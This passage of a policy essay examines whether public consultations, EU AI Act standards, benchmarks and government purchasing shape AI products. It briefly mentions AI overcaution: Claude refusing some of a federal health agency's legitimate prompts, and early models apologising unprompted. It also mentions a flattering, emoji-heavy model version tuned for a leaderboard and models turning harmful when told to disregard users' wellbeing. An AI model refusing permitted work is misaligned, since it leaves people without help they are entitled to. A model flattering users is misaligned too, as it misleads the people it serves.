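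The bias test checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The Public model improved most on disability and physical appearance. The team thought the model's accessibility principle might explain the improvement on disability, but described the overall difference in bias as small.

Another test compares a model's opinions with those of Americans in surveys. The Public model scored two to three percentage points lower than the Standard model for every political group, so its answers resembled the population's less even though a representative sample had written its constitution. It more often declined to give an opinion, probably because its constitution stressed impartiality. The lower score is a problem only if the aim was to imitate people, since they may well want a chatbot that doesn't express political opinions.

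The models also differed in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

Engineers' choices mattered as much as the constitutions' text. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses, because the training data rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Anthropic fixed this by reducing the weight of that data. It also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. Such principles could be in the constitution without affecting the model.

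### What reached Claude

According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added one principle from the public exercise to those it used for Claude 3, a commercial product. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023. Anthropic credited the addition with reducing stereotype bias, although Claude 3 differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

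Adding the disability principle is uptake at the third level, but it is only one principle out of 75. The principle about consulting other sources is closer to the goal of a chatbot that does not foster dependence, and Anthropic did not report adding it. The disability principle had good test results and was unlikely to drive customers away.

In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic gave the technical reason that models apply principles better in new situations if they understand the reasoning behind them. But the change also left no obvious place to put a one-line rule from the public.

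Anthropic asked experts and earlier Claude models to comment on drafts, and it thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including a Catholic bishop, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. If the company, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. Regulation can influence those processes, but the public has no formal part in them.

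In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes that Anthropic's "product arm ignored the evidence" from its own researchers. They had shown that the public could help write a constitution and that the resulting model was better in some respects. The new constitution does not mention their experiment and, in Abiri's view, uses none of its lessons.

Abiri does not mention the principle in Claude 3, so Abiri's charge is too strong for 2024. Abiri also treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, although many of the differing principles do not conflict. But the charge is largely fair when applied to the 2026 constitution. Anthropic had two years to repeat the exercise with a larger or more international group and a method suited to the new format, but it consulted selected experts instead.

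Anthropic could reply that the experiment was too weak to govern a product. It covered one country, found only a small improvement in one area, and required so much technical help that the team doubted outsiders could have trained the models. A thousand people recruited by a survey company also have no authority over users in other countries, and elected governments have a better claim to that authority. Abiri would accept part of this reply, because the article asks for public institutions that can decide such principles and does not defend company consultations as a substitute. But these objections are reasons for a better process and do not explain why Anthropic has not announced one.

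Even if the public fully controlled Anthropic's constitution, some of the company's models would be unaffected. Askell and colleagues wrote it for the general-access models and acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Abiri notes that Anthropic told TIME models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. To limit military use, the public would therefore have to influence the company's contracts.

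Anthropic has since widened its consultations, though still mainly to people with relevant expertise. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation about how mentors help people resist pressure led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, although the pause itself may account for some of the effect. An outside idea can reach the engineers within months if they find it useful.

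Anthropic also invited outsiders to criticise the constitution, though it is not obliged to act on their advice. In response, *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommended that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. The 2023 list had drawn directly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### OpenAI's reviewers

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on model behaviour. OpenAI then gave the Spec to its model GPT-5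 Thinking and told it to rank the same answers according to the Spec.

People agreed with this ranking model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly over what a chatbot may say, particularly political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. If it counts pairs of answers, a model that ranked them at random would match people's choices half the time. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have matched people's choices nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by running the same model with no Spec, or with one with different rules.

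OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

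| Proposal | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed | Adopted | It clarified an existing principle |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Participants had not weighed child safety or emotional reliance |

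The adopted change was modest. The previous text, which OwnYourAI reproduces, allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text kept this condition and added that the permission covers any political topic, politician or party. LLMBase reported that tailored political content had substantial support among the participants, but OpenAI kept its restriction.

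There are good reasons not to follow the ranking directly. A participant who prefers a persuasive message tailored to one voter is judging a single answer, while OpenAI has to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million such messages. Participants might have preferred something different if the consultation had given them time to discuss such effects, but OpenAI considered the effects on their behalf.

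OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the lower levels contain defaults, such as a model's tone, which users and developers can change. The upper levels contain rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override, mainly to prevent serious harm or violations of the law. Caution about these rules is sensible, because a mistake in one affects everyone and is harder to correct than a mistake in a default. But it gives the public the least influence over the rules that users cannot change for themselves.

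### What happened to the deferred proposals

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March it postponed it again without setting a new date. The participants' support may have encouraged the plan, but so may demand from paying users. The delays had more to do with age checks and safety than with public opinion. The December 2025 edition of the Model Spec still prohibited helping anyone manipulate political views by targeting particular people or groups.

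OpenAI says public feedback, including formal consultations, has led to many changes in its Model Spec since 2024. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from its research, product, safety, legal and other teams approves the final text. Consultation participants have no vote on that approval.

A change in the Spec may also take time to reach the models. OpenAI writes the document to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, and training can lag behind it or produce unintended behaviour. In OpenAI's published tests, newer models complied with the Spec better than older ones. But the tests cover the whole document, so they do not show whether the sentence on political content changed any answers.

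### Meta's forums

Meta has consulted more people than either of the other two companies. It works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, which gives participants balanced briefing material, puts them in small online discussion groups and polls them before and after. In a 2022 forum, Meta and the lab asked more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, they brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss generative AI.

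Most participants in the 2023 forum thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they could behave in humanlike ways, as long as users knew about it. Meta published the results in 2024 and said they would inform its work. In January 2025 it announced that its assistant could remember details from users' conversations.

Meta's decision to build memory matched the public's wishes, but it is weak evidence that the forum influenced the company. OpenAI had started testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and an assistant that knows its users is more useful and harder to leave, so Meta had a commercial reason to build the feature whatever the participants wanted. The evidence would be stronger if participants had opposed memory and Meta had held it back.

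### When governments consult

The clearest case of a consultation changing products comes from Taiwan, where scammers were using celebrity deepfakes to advertise fake investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. About 450 people, selected to resemble the population, met online in small groups with help from a Stanford lab. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for ads and to share liability for victims' losses.

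In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both measures. Large platforms must identify advertisers, and they can be liable for losses if they leave fraudulent advertisements online. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) for failing to disclose required information about advertisers. The sum was trivial for Meta, but the company was now legally required to follow the public's recommendation.

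Taiwan had already introduced similar duties for investment advertisements in 2023, and ministers were preparing wider measures against fraud, so the assembly was not the only cause of the law. It may have decided how strict the new rules were, or made it easier for legislators to resist the platforms. Or it may have endorsed a law that would have passed anyway.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows that people can disagree about how far a government adopted citizens' proposals even when every proposal is public. In 2019 the government asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The citizens delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron rejected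 three.

By that count, the government accepted 98% of the proposals. But in spring 2021, after the government had presented its climate bill, the environmental news site Reporterre judged that only about 10% of them had been taken up as the citizens had written them. The citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The way short flights were handled explains much of the gap. The convention wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes a train could cover in under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice affected three routes from Paris. A government can count this proposal as implemented, a critic can count it as rejected, and an analyst can give it half a point. A simple percentage also gives a proposal to change a label the same weight as one to renovate every house in the country.

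Air France had already stopped flying those three routes in 2020, as a condition of its state rescue during the pandemic. The ban did keep other airlines from taking over the routes. But someone who compared the number of flights before the convention and after the law would credit the citizens with a decision the finance ministry had made for another reason.

### What would have happened anyway?

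The same problem affects nearly all of these cases.

| Case | Highest level of uptake with good evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test model (2023) | Model trained differently, in an experiment | Any new list of sensible principles might have had a similar effect |
| Claude 3 (2024) | Model trained differently, on one principle | Other changes in training reduced bias |
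| Claude's constitution (2026) | None from the public | |
| OpenAI's survey (2025) | Behaviour document changed | Staff might have clarified the wording anyway |
| Meta's forum on AI (2023) | Results published | |
| Taiwan's assembly (2024) | Product decisions changed, through a law | Legislators were already extending earlier rules |
| French climate convention (2019–20) | Product decisions changed in part, through a law | Other policies had the same effect first |

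Only Anthropic's experiment had a built-in comparison. The two models differed only in their constitutions, so any consistent difference between them must have come from the text. But Anthropic trained only one model of each kind, and small results might have changed if it had repeated the training with other random settings. The experiment also cannot show that public authorship mattered, because it compared the public's list with the company's, and an employee who had thought of accessibility could have written the same principle.

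Stanford's deliberative polls often include a control group that answers the questions without taking part in the discussions. Comparing the two groups shows whether deliberation changed participants' views, but not whether the forum influenced the company's decisions.

A better test would have independent researchers give the company a random half of the proposals from a consultation and withhold the rest for a year. Suppose there are 40 distinct proposals, and the company makes 12 of the 20 changes it was told about and 9 of the 20 it was not. The consultation then probably accounts for about three changes, although the company could report that it had adopted 12. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size with only 40 proposals, so researchers would have to combine several consultations. The method also delays good proposals, so it is unsuitable for urgent safety problems.

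More simply, a company could publish its planned changes before it consults the public, so that anyone could see which plans it altered. Adopting a proposal that it had opposed or that reduced its revenue would be especially informative. None of the three AI companies has clearly adopted such a proposal after a consultation. Taiwan's platforms accepted a costly change, but they did so because the law required it.

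### Is consultation publicity?

Sceptics argue that companies consult the public mainly to look democratic, and companies do have an incentive to do so. Anthropic claimed in a policy memo that its method increased representation, accountability and transparency. The experiment did make the origin of the principles more transparent, but participants could not hold the company to account because they had no say in which of their principles Anthropic added to Claude's constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's nonprofit partner, pointed to New York Times coverage in its announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic received that attention for a model it had built only as an experiment.

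But these companies also published material that they would have left out if they had only wanted publicity. Anthropic described its discarded choices, annoying early models and probable mistake with the prompts, and it released the data and code behind the public constitution. OpenAI published its participants' responses and named popular proposals that it had not adopted. Outsiders can therefore check the companies' accounts and criticise them, as Abiri did using Anthropic's findings.

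The choice of questions is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated the exercise, agreed to exclude statements about what the product should be able to do. OpenAI chose the prompts and asked people to rank individual answers. A person could complete either exercise without learning how the company earned money or which models it planned to build. OpenAI announced its first advertisements less than five months after publishing its survey, but ranking four answers had given people no way to say whether they wanted advertisements.

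Public consultation can be sincere and still have little effect on the goals that matter most commercially. The researchers who run it may want to share power, but they usually control only the wording of a document or the design of an experiment. Executives decide whether a chatbot carries advertising, and they have not put that decision to a public panel.

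## Do technical standards change what companies build?

Technical standards turn a general goal into a procedure that engineers can follow or a test that a product can pass. They exist for most manufactured goods, including plugs and pacemakers. The European Union (EU) relies on them for its 2024 AI Act, which leaves many hard questions unanswered. For example, the Act requires makers of some AI systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level.

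The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing, must meet requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbot makers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no new requirements for most other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A companion chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so the standards that the EU has requested largely do not cover the goal of preventing dependence.

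### From request to citation

EN 18286, which covers quality management, is the first standard to get through the whole process. It sets out the written procedures a company needs for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring a high-risk system. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises people who expect it to mean a good product.

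In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on high-risk AI. The Commission has to consult interested parties on such a request and get member states to approve it, according to *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

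The committee started a formal project on quality management only in October 2024. A year later its draft went to public enquiry, which gave national bodies 12 weeks to collect comments and vote. They approved the final text in June 2026. The Commission then checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records.

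Citation gives a harmonised standard its legal force. Authorities must now presume that a company following EN 18286 meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems.

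The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses. A company selling a hiring tool can follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove that the tool's data and accuracy are adequate.

### Late standards and a later law

EN 18286 is still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the remaining standards as in development. Three drafts reached public enquiry in May 2026: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and a cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, with publication planned for January 2027. The Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models.

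In a presentation to the Council of the EU, the standards bodies attributed the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. They had already tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at public enquiry could also skip the final vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

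The EU delayed the law because the standards were late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, passed its final vote on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Bans that the omnibus added | None | 2 December 2026 |
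| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission first proposed linking the dates when the high-risk rules take effect to the availability of standards. That would have given companies that dislike the rules a reason to slow down the standards committee. The final law has fixed dates, so further delay in the committee would not automatically postpone the rules, although legislators could postpone them again. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the omnibus only bought time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments left those demands mostly in place.

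### Who sits on the committee

Experts receive no fee for serving on JTC 21, so most need an employer or client who wants them there. Companies also pay membership fees to the national bodies that appoint experts. For its study *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2025) tried to find out who these experts were. The committee does not publish its members' affiliations, so the group searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, for people who mentioned the committee.

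It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. National committees looked similar. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

The European Commission described a different mix of experts in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both counts could be roughly right. People chose whether to mention the committee on LinkedIn and whether to answer the questionnaire, and a freelance consultant might count as industry in one and as independent in the other.

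Counting committee members also misses much of the influence on standards. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, and those bodies cast the votes. One expert described people from seven countries making the same argument, and said they all had the same line manager.

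The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. According to the Commission, their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average and cover standards of every kind. The organisations cannot vote, but they have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported that ANEC, which represents consumers, worked on the text from the start and welcomed the result.

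Large companies also lost the main dispute over EN 18286. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The dispute delayed work on EN 18286 by more than a year. The Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. Companies can probably delay and influence a standard more easily than they can replace the law's aim.

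Outsiders still cannot follow most of this work. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and standards bodies depend on selling finished standards, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

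### A good procedure and a bad product

ISO/IEC 42001 governs how a company works. The company adopts a policy on AI, assesses the effects of its systems, chooses safeguards from a list or adds its own, and reviews the results. An outside auditor can then certify it. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as a maximum temperature for a kettle's handle.

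An imaginary company sells a companion chatbot and wants a certificate. Its policy lists emotional dependence as a risk. A survey finds that 6% of users see less of their friends than before they subscribed. Managers discuss the figure, add a help page, and accept the remaining risk because a less absorbing chatbot would lose subscribers. An auditor finds the policy, the survey, the minutes and the help page in order. The company can earn its certificate honestly while the chatbot continues to foster dependence.

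A product standard could prohibit the chatbot from messaging users to restart a conversation, or limit how often, in a fixed set of test conversations, it discourages them from seeing friends. An inspector could then fail the chatbot regardless of what was in the minutes.

EN 18286 is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 because it ties a company's procedures to legal duties. Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not let companies pick from a list of safeguards. But EN 18286 still regulates the organisation, while under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The committee had little choice in this case because Article 17 requires a management system. The coming standards on data and accuracy will be a better test of whether the committee can set requirements for the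 product itself.

Setting the properties an AI system must have is difficult for more than technical reasons. To limit bias in a hiring tool, a standards committee must decide how much discrimination to tolerate, which technical expertise cannot settle. The committee can avoid that decision by requiring a procedure instead, which leaves each company to decide. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there."

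### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker instrument, a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from hundreds of organisations, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

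The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter requires companies to describe each model on a standard form. The copyright chapter requires them, among other things, to respect websites' machine-readable requests not to be copied. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Their developers must assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

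OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's current revenue, its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion.

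It is hard to tell what signatories changed, because much of what they send to the AI Office is confidential. The clearest candidate is their treatment of manipulation risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracked. Three months later, it agreed to a code that requires it to assess harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The timing suggests that the code had some influence, but Google presented the addition as the result of its own research.

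Many of the other measures followed existing practice. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the code's third draft with companies' own documents and found precedents at several companies for most of the draft's safety measures. Those documents were promises, however, and the code made it harder for companies to abandon them quietly.

Companies also pressed for weaker terms. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a Corporate Europe Observatory report that accused them of successfully weakening the code, and adds that the US government wrote to the Commission to object to it. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself, which is also the weakness of a management standard. Signing the code therefore did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its stricter pause commitment in February 2026.

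### Standards in older fields

No study has yet measured whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI products better. The closest older standard is ISO 14001, which requires a company to manage its effects on the environment but sets no limit on pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites that were major sources of air pollution. Certified sites reduced their emissions more than others did. The result held after Potoski and Prakash adjusted for earlier emissions and for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek a certificate.

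Philippe Barla (2007) found a weaker effect at 37 paper mills in Quebec, using monthly measurements from before and after certification. Discharges of organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water fell by about 9% on average, but suspended solids and the volume of waste water did not improve. The effect varied greatly between mills.

Management standards can therefore reduce harm, at least modestly. But governments already limited and recorded pollution from these sites, so managers had legal targets to meet and researchers had figures to analyse. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of how many people become dependent on a chatbot or how many applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects.

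Do Not Track had a clearer purpose and still failed. It was a signal browsers could send to ask websites not to follow the user around the internet. Firefox introduced it in 2011 and other browsers soon added it. In a 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, about 23% of American adults said they had turned it on, but almost every site ignored it.

Obeying the Do Not Track signal, which browsers could easily send, cost advertising companies money. Sites faced no penalty for ignoring it, and users could rarely tell when they did. The web's main standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium, spent years trying to get privacy advocates and advertisers to agree on what a site had to stop doing when it received the signal. Advertisers promised in 2012 to respect it, but objected when Microsoft turned it on by default, saying it no longer expressed a user's choice. Their trade group left the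 negotiations in 2013, and the consortium closed its working group in 2019.

Global Privacy Control, a successor to Do Not Track, sends much the same signal, but California treats it as a legally binding request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid the state $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to honour such requests. Companies could now lose money by ignoring the signal.

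Television captioning shows that a law can change what companies build by setting a precise product standard. In the 1980s, deaf Americans who wanted captions had to buy a separate decoder for around $200, and few did. Congress then required that, from July 1993, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more include a decoder. Manufacturers all faced the same small cost, so none lost customers by complying, and soon nearly every household that bought a new television had access to captions.

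Websites have improved much less. The nonprofit WebAIM uses software to scan the home pages of a million popular sites for breaches of the main accessibility guidelines. It found at least one breach on 97.8% of pages in 2019 and on 94.8% in 2025. A television maker only has to build the decoder in once, whereas a website can break the guidelines every time someone adds a picture. American government pages, which have a specific legal duty to follow a technical standard, had fewer than half as many errors as the average page. They also tend to be simpler and carry fewer advertisements, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

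The caption decoder succeeded because it was a specific component that anyone could check for, and no manufacturer could sell a television without it. Do Not Track didn't define its central duty, and companies could decline to follow it. The AI Act is closer to the decoder rule in legal force, since every company selling high-risk systems in the EU will have to comply, but its only finished standard is closer to ISO 14001 in what it regulates. A rule about whether a chatbot may start conversations could work much like the decoder rule, but dependence on a chatbot develops over months and is as hard to observe from outside as tracking was.

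### Benchmarks as informal standards

AI developers already build to one kind of standard, the benchmark, though no law requires them to. Benchmarks are public tests that score models on tasks such as mathematics or programming, and companies publish the scores in their launch announcements. Good scores attract customers and investors, so developers have a reason to optimise for them.

Technical standards do change what companies build, sometimes in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 model to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked about thirtieth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch, which let it publish only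 the best result. The experimental version was chattier and used more emojis than the released one, so a benchmark based on what people like rewarded some of the same pleasing behaviour that makes flattery profitable.

Optimising for a test can also produce real ability. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models did about as well on both.

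There are also tests of whether models protect users' wellbeing, but there is much less public evidence that these have changed products. In November 2025 the group Building Humane Technology published HumaneBench, which tested 15 models in 800 situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when instructed to disregard the user's wellbeing. This result is useful because businesses that build on a model can give it such instructions. But no frontier company has publicly credited HumaneBench with a change to its models, and few customers choose a model by its HumaneBench score.

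The closest thing to evidence that standards change what companies build comes from a test that OpenAI wrote for itself. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. An updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations on this subject, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI evidently could train a model towards this goal once it had a way to score the results, and it did so while selling the product.

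OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model and reported the result, so outsiders cannot tell how far the test reflects what users or their families would want. The test also scores the model's answers, not what happens to people. A model could respond well whenever a user says they prefer it to their friends, and that user could still talk to it every night. Researchers would have to follow users for months to measure the effect on them, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model wants a score by the next morning.

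## Can governments steer AI by buying or building it?

A government can write a goal into its own contracts without waiting for a standards committee, and any supplier that wants a contract must meet that goal. But public bodies are only some of an AI company's customers, and the others benefit only if the company also changes what it sells to them.

### How a public purchase reaches other customers

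A government can place an order large enough to pay for a technology that hardly anyone else will buy yet. According to the economist John Tilton (1971), American military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits that US companies produced in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33, and other customers were buying nearly two-thirds of the output. Governments could hardly repeat this with general-purpose AI, because private demand for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products is already enormous. They could more plausibly do it with a tool that has few likely buyers, such as one for retraining aircraft mechanics.

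Public bodies can also set conditions on what they buy. Since 2001, US federal agencies have generally had to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A company that adds screen reader support to win these agencies' business will probably keep it in the version it sells to other customers, since removing it would take extra work.

A less popular condition may not spread in this way. Suppose a government demands a redesign that costs F to develop and offers a contract worth G in profit. The company can sell the new design to everybody, which costs it L if its other customers like the product less, or it can spend S on a separate government version. It accepts the contract if

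G > F + min(S, L)

and it changes the product for everyone if L is smaller than S. If F is $20 million, S is $15 million and L is $5 million, the company will accept any contract worth more than $25 million, and all its customers will get the new design. If L is $40 million, the company will want more than $35 million and will build a separate version.

AI companies already build specialised models for governments. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not fully cover specialised models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), when a federal health agency used the ordinary commercial Claude, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem for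 that agency. A condition in a military contract may therefore never affect the chatbot the public uses.

### From police cameras to shops

Working for a government can also give a company data it could not get elsewhere. Chinese police forces hold huge amounts of street video, and a company that wins a contract to analyse it can use the footage to train facial-recognition software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether such contracts also led companies to build more products for private customers.

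They linked 7,837 facial-recognition firms to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. They called a police contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median area, and data-poor otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-poor for 532.

A simple comparison of firms with and without contracts would mislead, because better firms win more contracts and a contract also brings money and prestige. The study's triple-difference design therefore combines three comparisons: each firm before and after its first police contract, firms at different stages on the same date, and data-rich contracts with data-poor ones. In slightly simplified notation,

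yᵢₜ = γᵢ + αₜ + aₖ + bₖDᵢ + error

Here yᵢₜ is the number of products of one type that firm i has released by half-year t. Lasting differences between firms are captured by γᵢ, and αₜ captures anything that affects the whole industry in half-year t. The term aₖ is the change k half-years after a data-poor contract. Dᵢ is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-poor one, so bₖ is the extra change after a data-rich contract.

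| Additional products three years after the first contract | Data-poor | Data-rich | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The extra data raised firms' commercial output by 20.2% and their government output by 51.9% from pre-contract levels, so firms did not neglect private customers to serve the police.

Before their contracts, the two groups released software at similar rates, which supports a causal reading. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for firms' age, funding and earlier output, and when they looked only at firms whose first contract was outside their home province. But the study counts releases and doesn't measure their quality or sales, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time.

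Such contracts can support commercial uses that police forces presumably did not intend, such as helping shops recognise their customers. A health service could use the same method deliberately, for example by sharing anonymised scans only with developers who build both tools that read scans and tools that teach junior doctors to read them.

### Green buildings and health records

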